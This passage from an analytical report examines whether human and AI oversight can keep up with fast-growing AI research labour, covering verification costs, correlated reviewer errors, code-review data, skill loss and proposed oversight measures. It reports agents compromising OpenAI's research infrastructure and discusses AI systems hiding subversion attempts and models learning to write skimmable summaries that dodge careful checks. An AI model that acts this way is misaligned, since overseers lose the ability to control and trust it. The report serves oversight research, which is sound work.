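where X is the total amount of execution, such as coding, running experiments and collecting data. Fourie's benchmark value for β is 0.6. If the leader's judgement stays fixed, each doubling of execution raises output by 52%, and five doublings raise it eightfold. Fourie assumes that β lies between 0.4 and 0.8, which would make the increase over five doublings anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold.

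In this model, a fixed supply of judgement slows growth but never stops it, because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between judgement and execution at 1. The formula also assumes that a neglected project always contributes something. In AI research, a neglected project can do damage, for example by introducing a fault into the training code that every later experiment uses. If it does, more execution with the same supervision could reduce output.

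Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will become the scarce input for the economy as a whole. More computing power keeps making it cheaper for AI to do a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people. They write that cost as

*w* · *t* / *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a poor choice of research direction might take years to show. Agents' work adds to the economy's productive capacity only if it is cheap enough to automate and also cheap enough to verify. Companies may still use the rest, which can look useful while it wastes resources.

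Multiplying the wage by the whole waiting time seems too pessimistic for research, since a reviewer can check other work while a training run finishes. Catalini and colleagues justify it by treating the expert as liable for the outcome until it is known. That assumption better describes someone who insures the work than a colleague who reviews it.

Their mathematics also leaves out how many tasks people have time to verify. It determines only which kinds they can afford to verify. In their model, if people can afford to verify code, doubling the number of coding agents doubles the amount of verified code, even with the same few reviewers. Catalini and colleagues do argue that the supply of experts can't keep up with the number of agents, so companies will have to ration checks and take samples. But they only sketch this argument and leave the formal version for later. The capacity sum adds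 the missing limit. At a given depth of checking, verified work stays at H/*t* however many agents the company runs.

Their point about experience is stronger. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and in the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the hours people spend on hands-on work and deliberate practice. If agents take over half of those hours and nobody makes up the loss with practice, experience eventually halves and each check takes twice as much staff time. The oversight capacity of a constant-size staff would then shrink, with the same effect on the capacity sum as another doubling of AI labour. Chan and colleagues also worry that researchers will lose their detailed knowledge of the systems they oversee. But they also note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

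Some work is also much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, and another is speeding up a program, which a company can check by measuring how fast it runs. If machines could fully check 90% of agents' work, people would have a tenth as much to check. That would offset a little over three doublings of AI labour, or about 13 months of growth if it doubles every four months.

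### What AI reviewers save

AI reviewers are the main way to make checking grow as fast as the work, because a company with enough computing power can run more of them whenever it runs more agents. Suppose an AI reviewer reads everything and passes 5% of it to people, who spend half an hour on each agent-hour they receive. At the start, this takes 620 hours of human time a day, compared with 12,400 if people check everything. After the work doubles five times, it takes 19,840 hours a day, about five times what the staff have. They could keep up only if the reviewer passed on no more than about 1%.

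A company can rely more on such a reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the agents. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second model accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so the second model catches 95% of the first one's errors. At worst, the first model accepts every false claim that the second does. Both then accept the same 5% of false claims, and the second model catches only half of the first one's errors.

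Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *c* · √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁) · *p*₂(1−*p*₂))

The measured correlation between models' written answers was about 0.25. At that level, the two models in the example would make shared errors on 2.1% of false claims. The second model would still catch almost 80% of the first one's errors, saving a lot of human time. But four times as many errors would get through as a company would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

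Choosing a reviewer from a different family of models doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by reading their internal activity as they judged statements. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second way of reading the activity, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of each model mattered more than how different the two were. Both models judged the same ready-made statements, and the correlation may be higher when one reviews what another has written.

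Shared errors may also become a larger part of the problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number that get past an AI reviewer could still fall. Adding more AI reviewers has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

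A second review by the same model has some value too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of such reviews overlapped by only 52%. Some of the additional findings could be false alarms, which would take up people's time.

A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate specification can check code only against itself, not against what its users wanted. If people write down what a program must do, AI reviewers can apply that description to every later version. Human effort then grows with the number of different things the company wants built, which may rise more slowly than the amount of code.

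### Checking the AI reviewers

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because a company records more of its work as verified while errors that both AIs share accumulate. They assume this effect is large but do not estimate it. A company has to test its AI reviewers to find out how large the effect is in practice.

Some tests need very little human time. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the test can reveal an error without anyone knowing which claim is false. However, it misses a model that consistently gives the wrong answer, and in research it is often hard to find two statements where exactly one must be true.

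People can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the AI reviewer catches, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends for testing human reviewers. This takes little staff time, but it covers only the kinds of mistake people have thought of. To find other kinds, they have to recheck a random sample of the work the AI reviewer approved.

A fixed staff can do this indefinitely if the company only wants to know the *rate* of missed errors, since the precision of a sample hardly depends on the total amount of work. If the company wants to limit the *number* of missed errors, the acceptable rate halves each time AI labour doubles, and people need to check twice as large a sample to confirm that the work meets it.

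Suppose the company will accept at most ten missed serious errors a day. If the AI reviewer approves 24,800 agent-hours of work a day, people would have to recheck about 7,400 agent-hours and find no serious errors to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. If each agent-hour takes half an hour to recheck, this would use nearly all of the staff's checking time for one day. After the amount of approved work had doubled five times, they would have to recheck about 238,000 agent-hours, which would take 30 days. If the company replaced the AI reviewer with a newer model in that time, the staff would have to start again.

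## Oversight in practice: evidence on review and supervision

Software companies usually have a second programmer read each change before it joins the shared codebase. As Anthropic produced more code, this review had become what the company calls "a new bottleneck" by June 2026. Anthropic has not published how long changes wait for review or how much faster it could work with more reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how much the bottleneck slows its research.

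Anthropic now also has Claude read every proposed change, looking for bugs and security flaws. The company tested this reviewer on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't. But if people keep missing the same fraction of bugs, catching a third of the ones they miss offsets only a 50% increase in code, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. The estimate also covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, whereas a bug in an experiment may just produce a wrong result that nobody questions.

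Some people at AI companies have mostly stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at a stage where AI systems review the code automatically and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual remarks, but they suggest that a company can relieve a review bottleneck by reading less code as well as by merging less.

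### Code review when AI writes the code

The most detailed independent evidence comes from a mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

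The company reached its goal after ten months. By then it labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes that received | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
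| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes that received a comment from a person rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

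The amount of careful review each person did therefore stayed roughly fixed, like the supply of checking hours in the capacity sum. But a programmer could probably manage far more than three commented reviews a month. The limit was the time people gave to careful review alongside their other work, and the company could have increased that time by writing less code.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same person in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and his colleagues see this as the bottleneck expected when AI speeds up writing but not reviewing. But a queue alone would delay all changes equally, so the gap suggests that AI-written changes are harder to review or that reviewers put them off.

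Less human review did not cause a visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. People undo a change only when they notice a problem, so reading less code could itself keep the share of undone changes low.

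Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly available AI research code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors with signs of AI use roughly tripled. Human reviewers still looked at most changes, but they wrote only 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines of AI-assisted code as in early 2024. With three times as much code, that rate gives about the same total number of comments as before, which again looks like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work.

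For code without signs of AI use, the rate fell to 46%. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of changes by the end, so this group probably contains a lot of AI-written code. Comments per line are also a rough measure of attention, because reviewers may have less to say about routine code or may leave small points to an AI reviewer.

The accounts that submitted the most changes received the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 changes in a single quarter. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of those accounts' changes, compared with about half in early 2024.

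Developers describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews. It concludes that AI-written code pushes reviewers to check less thoroughly or to consider only high-level concerns. It also reports that 27% of developers met subtly incorrect code in review about half the time or more. One developer described an AI fix that would have broken the way people normally view their email. The team noticed the problem only after adding the fix to the codebase.

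AI reviewers can reduce manual work, but they don't always speed up review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers added comments without shortening the time to approval.

### How often people step in

People also supervise agents while the agents work. In more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported those hours as the time the agents took. An agent may finish much sooner, so someone running several could have to step in far more often than every few hours.

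The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents couldn't finish alone fell from 87% in March to 65% in October. But researchers also gave agents much more to do, and agent running time per researcher grew at least 5.7-fold. If the mix of tasks and the running time of each had stayed the same, the number of tasks that agents couldn't finish alone would have at least quadrupled. A fixed staff could have kept up only by spending less time on each or letting more fail.

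Anthropic's staff have also been correcting Claude less often. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without corrections on 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so the success rate does not reflect human review.

Neither company says how long an intervention takes, so nobody can calculate how many agents one person can supervise. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that intervening doesn't require understanding. A researcher may see that a run has failed and tell the agent to try again without learning why it failed. A falling intervention rate is reassuring only if people would notice an agent going wrong, and recent models are generally harder to monitor than earlier ones.

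### Whether people lose the skill to check

Catalini and colleagues worry that people who stop doing the work get worse at checking it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make people worse at supervising them. They cite studies linking long use of automation to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. Users who must repeatedly approve agent actions also stop paying close attention. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests, so this shortcut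 is risky.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models on approvals from tired supervisors, the models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even less likely.

Bodkin and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from other settings, such as essay writing, or from people's accounts of their own experience. They also cite a more relevant test, a set of randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without saving significant time on average. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, but weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have. A company with a fixed staff might therefore notice little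 at first and have more trouble as newcomers replace its experts.

People may adapt to overseeing agents as they did to search engines, but nobody has measured how quickly skilled AI researchers lose or regain the ability to check agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They also argue that a search engine only returns information for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps.

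Loss of skill would probably reduce the share of AI work that staff can check by less than growth in AI labour does. If checking took a fixed staff 25% longer after a year, they could check 20% less work. AI labour that doubles every four months would cut the share they could check by 20% in under six weeks. The effect of skill loss on the quality of checking could be more serious. A company that is short of time can check a smaller sample, but the sample is of little use if the checkers no longer recognise the errors.

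Preventing this would also take staff time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI. If researchers did so for one afternoon a week, they would use a tenth of their working time to protect their ability to check work in future.

### Backlogs outside AI companies

Other scientists also report that AI produces more than they can follow up. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

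These backlogs show a shortage of testing capacity, which isn't always a shortage of people. A biologist may have to wait for laboratory equipment or for cells to grow. AI researchers can test most ideas on computers, so a similar backlog in their field could come from a shortage of chips. A growing list of poor hypotheses also might not hold back discovery, and the survey didn't measure how good the hypotheses were, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

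Researchers in the survey reported saving about seven hours a week with AI. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which for a seven-hour saving is more than an hour and three quarters a week. Checking therefore took noticeable time, but more than half of these researchers spent no more than a quarter of their saving on it.

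These findings come from people who mostly used AI to help with their own work. A scientist who saves seven hours a week can spend two of them checking the AI's output, but one who receives the output of a hundred agents may not be able to check even a small part of it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

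Anthropic has had similar trouble outside code review. Its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. In a security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and the bottleneck became fixing flaws rather than finding them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking does not always get harder as AI produces more. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the scientists' survey, notes that someone has to test a predicted protein function in a living system, whereas a mathematical proof only has to follow formal rules, which a computer can check.

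Programmers can use machine-checkable proofs to show that software has a particular property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. People had rarely written proofs like these because it took so long. Proving that the seL4 operating system kernel was correct took 20 person-years.

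With proofs like these, a company needs far less human checking for each new piece of code. A person has to decide which property matters and make sure that the formal statement expresses it. A proof checker can then test any number of proofs, including those for later versions of the program.

However, a proof covers only the property in its statement. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't show that they give the right answer.

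A training program could pass formal verification and still train on the wrong data. Formal proofs also can't show that an experiment was worth running or that its result will hold for a larger model. They are most useful for the software that research depends on, such as the barriers that keep agents inside their test environments. They would leave people more time to judge the research itself.

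### When OpenAI made research wait

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed some of its research to meet safety requirements. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it strengthened and tested its research systems and extended its monitoring.

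OpenAI imposed a second restriction on August 7, when early evidence suggested that the new Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. It required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, and the resulting 17.2% increase in those models' allocation offset about 85% of the drop.

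Those percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing power used in these workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Total use fell by only about 2%, so agents and chips stayed busy. Experiments per active experimenter still reached a record that month.

The restriction may still have held back research, since an experiment on an older model may be a poor substitute when a researcher wants to know how the newest one behaves. The computing figures don't show how far the restriction set back Astra itself.

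Research in this case waited for secure environments and better monitoring, which is also different from a shortage of reviewers. OpenAI doesn't say whether it waited for people to check results as well. Still, the case shows that a company can enforce a safety requirement even when this delays its most advanced model. It also shows why a rule covering one class of models may barely slow research as a whole. If agents move to less restricted work, staff may have as much output to check as before.

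### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

Most available evidence measures how much people review, not whether they review enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes measures that would help distinguish the two.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | How much time people spend reviewing AI work | Time doesn't show attention |
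| Defect retrospectives | Faults in a sample of AI work, grouped by how much review it had | Some faults appear much later |
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Staged attempts may be unrealistic |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | AI systems may hide them |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with or without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

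No single measure is enough to judge oversight. A fall in review time per hour of agent work is harmless if proofs and AI reviewers take over the checking and agents make fewer mistakes, but it is a problem if serious defects become more common in approved work or if oversight catches fewer staged attempts at sabotage.

Defect retrospectives would be the most direct measure, but they could make careful review look useless if people reviewed the riskiest work most carefully and it still had more faults than the rest. A company could avoid this by choosing some changes at random for thorough human review, then counting the faults that emerged in those changes and in the others over the following months. The difference, divided by the extra hours of review, would show how many faults each hour prevented.

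Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures determines when a company should stop. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. Those people have to explain, without AI help, how it works and why they made the main decisions. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on that research until they can.

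If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. These numbers don't depend on how many agents the company runs. Strictly enforcing the audits would limit a fixed staff to as much research as its members could understand between them, making human labour the binding constraint by design. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company.

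Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their measures are slow to show a problem. If a company finds a fault six months after its staff missed it, and AI labour doubles every four months, the staff now oversee nearly three times as much AI labour as they did then. Faster tests, such as planting known errors, can help. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A company could run both tests every week, and a supervisor who missed the planted errors could take a break or move to other work.
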